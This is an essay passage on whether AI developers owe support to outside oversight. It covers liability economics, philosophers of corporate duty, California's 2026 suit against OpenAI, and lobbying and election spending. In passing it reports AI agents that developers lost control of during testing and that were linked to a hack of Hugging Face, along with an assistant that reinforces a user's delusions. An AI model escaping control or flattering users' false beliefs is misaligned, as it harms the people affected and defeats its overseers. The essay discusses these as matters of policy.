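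Not everyone accepted the exemption. In *Global distributive justice and the corporate duty to aid*, Jackson (1993) extended John Rawls's theory of justice to argue that international companies have a prima facie duty to relieve suffering in the developing countries where they operate. *Intrinsic Values and Human Rights* is more selective, arguing that companies owe more when a right is closely tied to their industry, as healthcare is for a healthcare firm. It is hard to say which right is most closely tied to the work of a developer whose models have many different uses.

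Donaldson supports the limited view less than he first appears to. He used "aid" to mean help for people who have already lost what they had a right to. In his scheme, a grant that lets an evaluator catch a danger before it hurts anyone would count as protection, which companies can owe. The lecturer's summary lists physical security among the rights at stake and gives the example of an employer who violates that right by failing to provide safety goggles, even where no local law requires them. But the examples mostly concern people whom the company employs or whose lives its business directly affects, so a duty to protect strangers against a rival's model needs a further argument.

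Donaldson also accepted, in *Moral Minimums for Multinationals* (1989), that a duty not to deprive can be expensive. In a footnote, he counted any act of forbearance as affordable, in the sense that everyone is able to refrain. On this view, a company must refuse to employ eight-year-olds full-time even in the unusual case that paying adult wages would probably bankrupt it. If the same holds for AI, a developer that cannot make a dangerous model safe must keep it off the market, even if this ruins the business.

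### Zuckerberg's version

Mark Zuckerberg gave a current statement of the limited view in a post on 15 September 2026, where he wrote that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely. As evidence of the ability, he pointed to Meta's delay of Muse, which Meta had not asked its competitors to match (Zuckerberg, 2026). He argued that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so a lab that neglects alignment (making models do what people intend) will fall behind. Labs also have an incentive because they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

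In the post rejecting Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg also endorsed independent evaluators, said that Meta already used them in several areas, and wished for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. A month earlier, he had announced that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He did not say that labs owe evaluators anything, or who should pay for the larger ecosystem.

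Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a stronger position the same day. He thought that a company should pause if it finds that its product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and that no new laws were needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Competition for customers probably does make models more obedient, but the customer is often not the person in danger. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers would want an agent that does exactly as it is told, and the hospital has no say in the purchase. Competition can also reward a lab for testing less. At an event on the day of Zuckerberg's post, Altman said that safety and monitoring should come before new capabilities, but admitted that people had reason to fear that competitive pressure would prevent it, according to 澎湃新闻's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026).

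Liability therefore has to give companies the motive to protect strangers, and it can be expensive. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, Thomas reported for Reuters. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. But if the states were right, neither customers nor the prospect of a lawsuit had stopped Meta from building the products that way, and the settlement came only after a generation of children had used them.

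### Can liability do the work?

Liability is attractive in theory. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm the safeguard prevents, without an inspector telling it to.

Liability deters less effectively when the harm could exceed what the company is worth, because a court cannot collect more than the defendant has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a developer is worth 100, and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10, but the developer can lose no more than 100, so its own expected cost is only 1. If a safeguard costing 3 would remove the danger, society would benefit from it, because it prevents an expected loss of 10. But the developer would be spending 3 to save 1, so it will not buy the safeguard if it thinks only of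 money.

The leading developers are rich enough to pay for most accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that California attracted in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But a pandemic caused by an engineered virus could cost many trillions. Much of a developer's wealth also depends on its valuation by investors, which would collapse after such a disaster, just when the victims needed the money.

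Sometimes nobody can tell whom to sue. An attacker might use three companies' models and delete the records, or modify an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a developer expects the courts to trace only a quarter of the harm it does, it has a financial reason to worry about only a quarter of it.

Liability also pays out after the harm is done. The prospect of paying may deter a company beforehand, but money cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue. Courts usually refine their idea of reasonable care through a series of accidents, which is a poor way to learn about a disaster that must never happen.

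One of the three main replies from defenders of liability is insurance. An insurer that could cover the full 1,000 would charge about 10 a year for a model without the safeguard and very little for a model with it, so the developer would have reason to spend 3 on the safeguard. But a developer that can lose only 1 on average has no reason to pay 10 for insurance. The state would have to make cover compulsory, and the insurer would need some way to check the safeguard, so the developer would still face outside inspection.

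Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, can help make up for harms that are never traced to the company responsible. If courts catch one case in four, they can charge four times the loss. Courts can't collect 1,000 from a company worth 100, but when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one, they could impose heavy damages while the company can still pay. This only works if small accidents come first and somebody finds out about them.

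Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Victims no longer have to prove carelessness, which helps when all the evidence is inside a developer's computers. But it can weaken the incentive to take precautions for a company that could not pay in full. For example, a developer worth 400 might face a 1 per cent risk of causing 1,000 in harm, which a safeguard costing 3 would halve. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected bill from 4 to 2, so it isn't worth buying. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so if the court counts the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it saves the whole 4. The safeguard benefits society under either rule, since it costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 5.

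These replies show that liability can do more than its critics sometimes allow, especially for harms of ordinary size. For the largest dangers, it seems to need support from compulsory insurance, inspectors or accident-reporting rules. Somebody must then provide that support, but it doesn't follow that developers have a duty to do so.

### California's case against OpenAI

In one use of liability law, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that this made OpenAI a public nuisance, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety. OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards since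 July and that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

A supporter of the limited view can welcome this suit, because it concerns only what OpenAI did with its own models and not whether the company supported anyone else's work. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. One of them, Florida, is suing for both negligence and strict liability, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported in June.

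The penalties in the California case may be small, however. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 of these as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for such a company. The court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

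The court order that California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking could matter more than the money. It would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Someone would then have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough, and judges rarely know how to contain hundreds of AI agents. In effect, California is asking a court to do part of a regulator's job four months after the attack.

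The case also relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI announced the attack in July, and the figure of more than 80 incidents comes from its reports to the attorney general. Bonta complains that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI's disclosures became evidence against it. If liability is all that keeps them careful, it also gives them a reason not to look too hard for incidents that outsiders would not otherwise discover.

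## Can the duty not to harm itself require outside oversight?

Almost nobody disputes that companies have a duty not to harm people. If this duty required developers to support outside oversight, even someone who rejects every positive duty would have to agree that developers owe this support. Philosophers who write about business and global poverty have made arguments of this kind, almost always without AI in mind. They all argue that a company cannot avoid some harms on its own, however careful it is.

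### Hsieh and Wettstein

Nien-hê Hsieh, a business ethicist at Harvard, made such an argument in *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009). Hsieh held that multinational companies working in countries without well-ordered institutions should help to bring such institutions about, and that this responsibility rests on the negative duty not to cause harm. In outline, the argument has four steps:

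1. Companies must not harm people.
2. Where laws, courts and inspectors are inadequate, a company's ordinary business will predictably harm people.
3. A company that operates there can avoid this harm only if the institutions improve.
4. It must therefore help to improve them.

Hsieh (2017), in *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society*, points out that the duty not to harm already binds managers as human beings, so an argument from that duty works even if a company cannot be a moral agent.

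The second step is harder to apply to AI. Hsieh was writing about countries without well-ordered institutions, whereas most leading developers work in countries with functioning courts and legislatures. But institutions that are adequate in general can still be inadequate for a particular technology. No American law requires an outsider to examine a frontier model before release, or sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The lack of a limit matters because, as Hsieh notes, almost every activity carries some risk of harm. If people had a claim against every such risk, almost everything would be forbidden. The duty must therefore be limited to undue risks, and a developer that decides for itself which risks are undue is judging its own conduct.

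The third step is the weakest. A mining company that treats its waste properly does not poison the river, whether or not the country has environmental inspectors. If it can't treat the waste, it can close the mine. Either way it avoids the harm without improving any institution.

Florian Wettstein, another business ethicist, replied to Hsieh in *For Better or For Worse* (2010). Wettstein agreed that companies have a duty to promote just institutions but denied that this duty follows from the duty not to harm. He thought it had to rest on a positive obligation, which he looked for in what the political economist Stephen Kobrin called "private political authority", the power over public affairs that some companies have acquired. On this view, political authority brings political responsibility, which includes more than not harming anyone. For example, we would not praise a government merely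 because its officials had attacked nobody.

Wettstein's argument is stronger than Hsieh's. Even setting aside the option to close the mine, Hsieh's argument has a problem of scope. A developer might need an institution to check its own models to be sure of harming nobody, but it doesn't need one that checks its rivals' models. The duty not to harm therefore can't explain why a company should promote good institutions for everyone. A narrower version of Hsieh's argument does hold. If a developer continues a dangerous activity that an institution could make safe enough but internal precautions could not, then supporting that institution is part of not harming people.

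One difficulty with Wettstein's alternative is that a company with too much power might have a duty to give it up. When the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle safety standards among themselves, it seemed to hand them private political authority. This could mean that the three companies now owe the public good standards, or that they should insist that the government do its job. Hsieh would have some sympathy with the second conclusion, having warned that companies lack formal mechanisms to hold them accountable, and that giving them a state's responsibilities could undermine the state's legitimacy. But a company that presses a government to take back a task is also supporting an institution, so the two philosophers' advice for AI may not differ much in practice.

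### Knowing whether a model is safe

Another argument concerns what a developer can know. It runs as follows:

1. A developer must not expose people to undue risk.
2. It should therefore not release a model unless it has good reason to believe that the risk is acceptable.
3. A developer gains a great deal by concluding that the risk is acceptable, which may bias its judgement without its noticing.
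4. A check by somebody who doesn't share this interest is the only reliable remedy.
5. The developer should therefore not release a model without such a check.

Bias matters even when the staff are honest. Suppose 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and an impartial team would catch nine of them and pass every safe model. Of the 91 models that pass, one is dangerous, or about 1 per cent. A team that wants to meet a launch date might explain away some worrying results and catch only five. Then 95 models pass, and five of them are dangerous, or just over 5 per cent. Both teams would sincerely report that they had found nothing wrong with the models they passed. Someone inside the company can't easily tell which kind of team it has.

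In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) develops the idea of a duty to find out. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must not put their own interests first. Lange argues that developers are in this position with people who use an AI assistant over weeks or months. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, the users cannot check whether it serves them, and the assistant's design encourages them to rely on it.

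For Lange, a fiduciary's duty of care includes an "obligation to know". Lange gives the example of a user prone to delusions whose assistant gradually reinforces them. The user may notice nothing wrong in any single conversation, but the developer could detect the pattern in data from many users. A developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look has breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. A developer also breaches the duty if it deliberately designs its systems so that it can't find out, and then cites users' privacy as an excuse.

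This duty begins with internal monitoring, since the developer has the data. But a fiduciary only has to make reasonable inquiries, and a developer could always say that more monitoring would cost too much, so Lange wants outsiders to review that claim. The reviewers should have no commercial relationship with the developer, access to its training data, monitoring systems and cost models, and the authority to publish their findings. A developer that calls monitoring infeasible without submitting the claim to such a review has not met the standard.

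Few of the arrangements that developers made in 2026 would clearly pass this test. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close on publication, although Anthropic can require some redactions. Accenture is investing in evaluation alongside Anthropic, which seems to be the kind of commercial tie that Lange wants reviewers to avoid.

Lange's argument, however, covers only what developers owe to users of long-running assistants, not what they owe to strangers whom someone else uses a model to attack. Lange also holds that fiduciary duties go beyond ordinary harm avoidance, so the paper does not show that the duty not to harm requires outside review. Protecting strangers requires a more general principle, such as that people who do something dangerous must first take reasonable steps to find out whom it might hurt. A hunter owes this to walkers he has never met. One careful look may be enough before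 firing a rifle, but if a mistake could kill thousands of people, it seems reasonable to ask for a second opinion from someone with no stake in going ahead.

A developer might answer that its own staff can give an impartial second opinion. It could pay its safety team the same whether or not a model goes on sale, and let the team report directly to the board. This would help, and Lange recommends a similar separation between the staff responsible for keeping users engaged and those who decide how the assistant treats users. But the company still chooses the team, sets its budget and can dissolve it. Outsiders have weaknesses too, including less knowledge of the model, so the best check probably combines internal and outside review.

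The argument from knowledge gives a developer good reason to let outsiders examine its own models and publish their findings. It does not show that the developer should pay for anyone to examine its rivals. If competent evaluators are scarce, the argument could justify some help for evaluators in general, because the developer needs someone to check its models. But the developer could also wait until an evaluator is free.

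### Harms that many companies cause together

In the usual examples of harm, one person's action is enough to injure somebody, as when a driver runs over a pedestrian. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, describes harms that no single person causes but to which many people each contribute a little. Flying to a conference adds to climate change, and buying a mobile phone may help to fund a war over the minerals in it. Once we count such contributions as harm, the duty not to harm affects what we eat, buy and throw away, and can be as demanding as any duty to help.

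Lichtenberg does not discuss AI, but competition between developers may produce harms of this kind. A developer that releases a safe model a month early gives its rivals a reason to cut a month from their own testing. If each company does this in turn, one may eventually release a model it hasn't tested enough. That company is most to blame, but the others helped create the pressure to test less.

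One objection is that a single agent's restraint makes no difference. In a version Lichtenberg considers, someone who gives $100 to a charity such as Oxfam can be fairly sure of helping somebody, while someone who cuts $100 worth of carbon emissions can't be sure of preventing any harm. This objection is weaker for AI developers than for drivers or airline passengers. There are only a few frontier companies, and they watch one another closely, so a decision by one can change what the others do. The objection still has some force, because if one company slows down, the others may take its customers.

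Lichtenberg also argues that making duties easier to fulfil is legitimate and even desirable. Outside oversight could do this for developers, since a testing rule that binds every company protects the careful ones from losing customers. But a company could accept that such a rule would be good without accepting a duty to help bring it about.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge makes a stronger claim about poverty. As Daskal (2013) explains in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, Pogge argues that affluent people harm the global poor by upholding an unjust world order. He considers an order unjust if it foreseeably leaves people without their human rights and some alternative would avoid this without creating comparably serious problems. He argues that people who uphold such an order must compensate its victims or work to reform it. Pogge calls this a negative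 duty because it derives from the duty not to harm, even though fulfilling it takes action.

Pogge judges whether a system harms people by comparing it with feasible alternatives, not with what came before. The segregation laws passed in the United States after the Civil War harmed black Americans, although slavery had been far worse. By analogy, a developer could not defend the current system merely by pointing out that AI has made most people better off. It would have to show that any much safer alternative was either infeasible or comparably bad in some other way.

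Others have extended this approach to companies. Gonzalez, in *Moral Duties of Transnational Corporation in Relation to Human Rights*, argues that a company can violate human rights by shaping and maintaining an institutional order that predictably leads to violations. To meet its duty, the company must either stop participating in the order or seek to reform it. Cornelissen (2021) similarly starts from a negative duty not to participate in unjust and coercive institutions, and adds positive duties to provide redress and work for reform. If competition under weak rules counts as such an order, every developer that takes part would have to work for better rules.

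Daskal thinks that Pogge's version of the argument claims too much. He compares four duties:

- not to kill;
- to rescue;
- not to participate in institutions that kill;
- not to participate in institutions that fail to rescue.

The last is only as strong as the duty to rescue, even though it tells people what not to do and so may look like a negative duty. Someone who considers rescue optional has no reason to accept it. Daskal argues that Pogge shifts between institutions that generate poverty and institutions that merely fail to prevent it. Daskal still thinks affluent people have some negative duties towards the global poor, but less extensive ones than Pogge claims.

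The same distinction applies to AI. Developers themselves create the competitive pressure to test less, and each is answerable for the danger it adds. The lack of a regulator who could stop a reckless company is instead a failure to prevent harm. A developer that does nothing about it may be failing in a positive duty, but it isn't harming anyone in the ordinary sense.

The argument also risks circularity. Pogge derives harm from injustice, so we must know what people are entitled to before we can say that a system harms them. If people are entitled to protection from dangerous AI, then upholding a system without such protection harms them. But a libertarian who denies this entitlement will also deny the harm, and the argument was supposed to persuade people who accept only negative duties. Calling participation in such a system harmful would also implicate cloud providers, chipmakers, subscribers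 and anyone whose pension fund owns shares in AI developers.

I doubt the broad argument survives these objections, and it would be safer to base a general duty of reform on something other than harm.

A narrower version is more convincing. A developer that deliberately pushes rivals to move faster, for example by rushing out a model to make one abandon its safety tests, contributes to the danger in a fairly ordinary sense.

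### Stopping instead

A developer can meet the duties in all these arguments without supporting oversight. Hsieh's argument rules out doing dangerous business where institutions are inadequate, the argument from knowledge rules out releasing a model without an impartial check, and Pogge's rules out taking part in a harmful order without trying to change it. In each case the company can either help provide what is missing or give up the dangerous activity.

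Gonzalez considers it unrealistic for multinational companies to stop participating, because they depend on the global order to operate. An AI developer has more options. It can hold back one model, as Meta did with Muse, and keep selling older ones, or it can let its rivals move first. A developer that always slowed down when unsure would owe evaluators nothing under these arguments.

Most developers would probably rather pay for the necessary oversight support than withdraw a model. If a new model would earn 100 and the support costs 5, a company forced to choose will provide the support. But withdrawing the model would wrong nobody, so the company owes the support only if it offers the model.

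Developers sometimes say that they can't stop because less careful companies would take the lead. This may be true, but a developer that gives this reason is continuing in order to protect the public, so it can hardly also say that it has no responsibility to protect the public from other companies' models.

Stopping also does not undo what a developer has already done. Lichtenberg points out that a bystander has a reason to save a drowning child, but someone who pushed the child in has an additional one. A developer cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer has a duty to help limit the damage, which might include giving money or expertise to the bodies that track its misuse.

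### Heath's rule against opposing regulation

A developer that slows down still has a duty not to undermine institutions that other people are trying to build. The philosopher Joseph Heath's "market failures" approach, which Hsieh summarises, is one of the clearest accounts of this duty. It starts from the reason for allowing companies to compete for profit. If all the bakers in a town agreed to keep bread expensive, they would all gain. Competition prevents this, which benefits everyone who buys bread.

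Markets work this well only under certain conditions. Buyers need to know what they are buying, for example, and sellers must not impose costs on people outside the sale. Regulation helps secure these conditions, so a company that fights such regulation undermines what justifies its pursuit of profit. Heath concludes that companies should not oppose regulation that aims to correct market failures. Wayne Norman, who helped develop the approach, describes a minimal duty "not to engage destructively" with attempts to find reasonable regulatory solutions.

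Heath's rule applies to AI, although it was not written for it. A model can endanger people who never bought it, and liability cannot fully cover the largest disasters, so a law requiring tests for such dangers would correct a market failure. A developer also could not excuse its opposition to such a law by saying that its rivals lobby too. *Human rights and assigned duties* argues that a company's duty not to undermine the division of moral labour is unconditional, so competitors' misconduct does not excuse a breach. However, its examples are tax evasion and corruption, whereas lobbying is legal and can give legislators useful information.

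It is also unclear which regulations Heath's rule protects. Hsieh objects that efficiency often can't settle whether a regulation is justified, because almost any rule makes somebody worse off. A developer may honestly think that a bill would raise costs without reducing danger. One reasonable test of such an objection is whether the developer proposes another rule for the same danger. If it opposes every proposed rule, its objections to the details are hard to take seriously.

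### Lobbying and election money

AI developers' spending on lobbying in Washington grew quickly. Anthropic spent only slightly more than $1 million in its highest-spending quarter of 2025, and OpenAI did not spend that much in a quarter until 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story, reported that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big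 Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

These sums do not show that anyone broke Heath's rule. The Financial Times described the companies as trying to limit regulation, but their official filings list only the topics they lobbied on. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that a listed topic does not reveal whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. OpenAI, for instance, lobbied on AI safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such protection could make it easier for developers to agree on safety standards.

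Election spending is easier to judge because it supports one side over another. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its biggest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, was set up to counter it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending on the midterms at at least $54 million and Public First's at more than $63 million.

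Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be used on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, since a gift that pays for a group's non-election work can let its other donors pay for campaigns.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent about $8 million against Bores, and another committee spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost 35 per cent to 39, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

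Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework instead of different rules in each state. Its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "embracing innovation and advancing responsible policies" in a statement quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In the same story, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused the network of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating the industry at all.

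Preferring national rules is compatible with Heath's rule if those rules would deal with the dangers at least as well as the state laws they replace. But Congress had passed no such rules when Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and the RAISE Act was one of very few American laws on frontier AI safety. Defenders of the network could reply that conflicting state laws are a real burden, especially for small companies, and that defeating Bores did not repeal any law. The campaign is still hard to reconcile with Heath's rule, because other legislators could see that sponsoring such a law might provoke a similar campaign against them, while no national replacement existed.

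It is less clear whether OpenAI is responsible. Brockman's donations were personal, and the company has publicly called for federal safety standards and a regulator. Many of its employees evidently thought their president's donations reflected on them. After the Bores race they protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. A company can publicly disagree with how its executives spend their own money, even if it can't control everything they do with it.

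Anthropic's donations support regulation, so they seem to comply with Heath's rule, unless the regulation mainly benefits Anthropic. But they also raise Hsieh's question of whether large political contributions and privileged access to legislators are consistent with the equal participation of all citizens. That question applies to both networks, and in the Bores race the side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents.

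In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the political influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI when they want to, but classifies it as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The midterms partly support that view. Most of Leading the Future's candidates won, but many were in safe seats, and most of those in competitive races lost. The group also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. But blocking a law is easier than passing one, so spending that decides few elections can still delay oversight for years. Heath's rule would require developers to give up that advantage, and the only burden on them would be laws they would rather not have.

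## Is there a separate duty to create missing institutions?

A developer that always slows down when it is unsure can satisfy the duty not to harm without supporting any outside body. Anyone who thinks this developer should still help build oversight needs a basis other than that duty. Pogge tried to derive duties of reform from the duty not to harm. *Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2005), a reply to Pogge, argues that positive duties matter too, and would matter even in a just world. Other philosophers have defended a positive duty to help build just institutions where none exist. Nearly all of them were writing about states, poverty or climate change, so it isn't obvious what their arguments imply for AI developers.

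### A duty that everyone has

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes a natural duty of justice with two parts. People must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. They must also "further just arrangements not yet established", at least when they can do so "without too much cost" to themselves. Rawls calls the duty natural, meaning that people have it without having promised anything, taken a job or accepted a benefit. Waldron's *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) defends this duty and notes that philosophers had paid it surprisingly little attention.

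Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. He thought they would want just institutions to be secure, and so would want everyone to have a duty to support them. Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds Rawls's arguments for the duty sketchy and unsatisfactory. The arguments are brief, but the duty has some appeal without them. If a town had no fire brigade, most people would think a resident who could easily help start one ought to, even if that resident had never caused a fire.

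Rawls applied the limit on burdens only to the part about new arrangements. A developer could therefore weigh the burden of helping before a just testing law exists, but would have to comply once the law is in force, even if complying is more burdensome than the earlier help would have been. How much is too much is a further question, and Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that the obligations of businesses and other collective agents are never too demanding.

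Rawls was writing about persons, so a company might deny that the duty applies to it. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *Collectives' and individuals' obligations*, argue that groups able to act as agents can have the same kinds of obligations as individuals. Hsieh (2004), in *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations*, starts from Rawls's later theory of relations between peoples. He concludes that companies from rich countries can, under some conditions, owe limited assistance to people in the developing countries where they operate, although this duty normally falls on governments.

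A more serious difficulty is that Rawls was mainly concerned with how institutions distribute rights, opportunities and wealth. An evaluator that tests whether a model could help someone make a virus does not obviously distribute any of these. To apply Rawls's duty to AI oversight, we have to add that justice requires protection from grave dangers that other people create. This addition is plausible, since security is one of Shue's basic rights, but a developer could reject it while accepting everything Rawls wrote.

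### Honest companies that disagree

Kant's argument relies less on a theory of fair distribution. He held that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the "state of nature", a condition with no public authority to settle disputes, and submit to common laws and courts. In a passage that Waldron quotes, Kant wrote that even good-natured people would not be safe from one another in that state, because each would have a right to do "what seems just and good to him".

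Something similar could happen among AI developers. Suppose three companies all sincerely try to avoid undue risk. One accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models will cause a catastrophe, another accepts 1 in 1,000, and the last accepts 1 in 100. The public then faces a total risk of about 1.1 per cent a year, nine-tenths of it from the last company. An impartial evaluator could confirm that all three companies meet their own standards, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has the authority to set a common limit. The most cautious company has no more right to impose its limit on the others than the least cautious one.

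Waldron reads Kant as saying that any legal order is provisional. People start by settling disputes with their nearest neighbours, because those are the most frequent and dangerous, and they must extend the legal order as their dealings with others expand. This would answer a developer who says it left the state of nature long ago because it operates in a country with laws and courts. Waldron was thinking of disputes over land and other resources, but a technology that lets a company in California endanger people in Kenya seems to be another reason to extend the legal order.

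For Waldron, an organisation must do more than announce good intentions to earn our support. It must be just, both in its workings and in the principles it applies. It must also be able to do its job, because nobody has a duty to support an organisation that cannot succeed. And there must be a good reason to recognise it instead of its rivals, a condition Waldron calls legitimacy. He wanted a single system of justice in each territory because rival systems might come into conflict. That reason applies to whoever sets binding limits on AI risk, but not to everyone who tests models. Two evaluators can examine the same model without conflict, and one may notice what the other missed.

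Waldron also distinguished insiders, whose claims an institution exists to settle, from outsiders. Insiders must accept its decisions, while outsiders only have to avoid undermining it. His example is the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing one person. French officials then obstructed the investigation, and many people believed they had urged the agents to lie in court. The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and had probably never benefited from them, but it was still wrong for them to sabotage its courts.

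This supports a duty not to obstruct oversight. Unlike Heath's, this duty does not depend on a theory of markets. An American developer that offers nothing in Europe would not have to obey the European Union's AI Office, but it would be wrong for that developer to help another company deceive the office.

### Working out who must do what

Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to find a weakness in a hospital's software, another's to write the attack, and a third's to write an email that tricks a nurse into opening it. Each request looks like ordinary work. Perhaps one of the companies should have noticed, but it is hard to say which until an arrangement such as a shared system for reporting suspicious use gives someone that task.

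In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties*, Ashford argues that negative duties, like positive ones, can need institutions to allocate them. Anyone who dismisses positive duties because nobody has specified who owes what to whom would therefore have to dismiss many negative duties too, including duties not to cause some of the most serious harms people now inflict. Ashford concludes that the rights corresponding to both kinds of duty are genuine before the necessary institutions exist, and that justice therefore demands reform.

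This should worry a developer that accepts only negative duties, because it may not know what those duties require until somebody builds the institution that would specify them. The argument is less helpful on who should build that institution, which may also require a group that does not yet exist.

Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, describes a couple trapped in a cave by a boulder while some tourists picnic outside. The tourists could easily move the boulder together, but none of them could do it alone, and each knows that the others are unwilling to help. By the time a rescue team arrives, the couple have brain damage. Valentini concludes that the tourists are bad people, but that none of them violated a duty to push, because pushing alone would have been useless. Similarly, Valentini thinks that if enough people refuse to build a just institution,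 the rest may have no duty of justice to try.

A developer could use this reasoning to excuse itself from working on common standards that it expects its rivals to reject. Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) offers a reply. Collins holds that only groups organised enough to make decisions can have duties to act. The tourists are not such a group, so they do not collectively owe the couple a rescue, and likewise the AI industry as a whole owes the public nothing. But individual agents can have duties to take steps towards forming a group that could act, and once this group exists, it acquires the duty to act. One of the tourists should presumably have tried to organise the others.

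Valentini accepts part of this, arguing that people should signal that they are willing to do their share unless the effort is clearly pointless. Otherwise each might wrongly conclude that nobody else would help, and that mistake would excuse them all. Mere doubt that the effort will succeed does not cancel the duty.

Frontier developers are easier to organise than most groups that philosophers write about. There are few of them, their executives know one another, and several already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Their refusals are also not always final. Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown on 15 September 2026 and signed the White House accord two weeks later, although the accord required much less. A duty of the kind Collins describes would require a developer to attend talks, help draft common rules, and state publicly which rules it would accept if its rivals did too.

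The work of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on SAFA looks like a step of this sort. Whether it is enough depends on what the resulting group could do. If only these three companies joined, SAFA could not ensure that somebody examined every advanced model, and its founders would have to recruit more members or seek a law that covers all developers.

### Making other developers comply

The developer that received the letter could still ask why its rivals' models are its concern. Philosophers have answered a very similar question about climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* distinguishes first-order responsibilities, such as cutting emissions or paying for the damage, from second-order responsibilities to ensure that others meet their first-order ones. For instance, governments can tax carbon, and citizens can campaign for the tax. Onora O'Neill drew the distinction,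 and Simon Caney applied it to the climate.

In AI, the first-order responsibility would be to build and release models safely. A developer that does so perfectly could still have a second-order responsibility to change the conditions that lead others to be careless.

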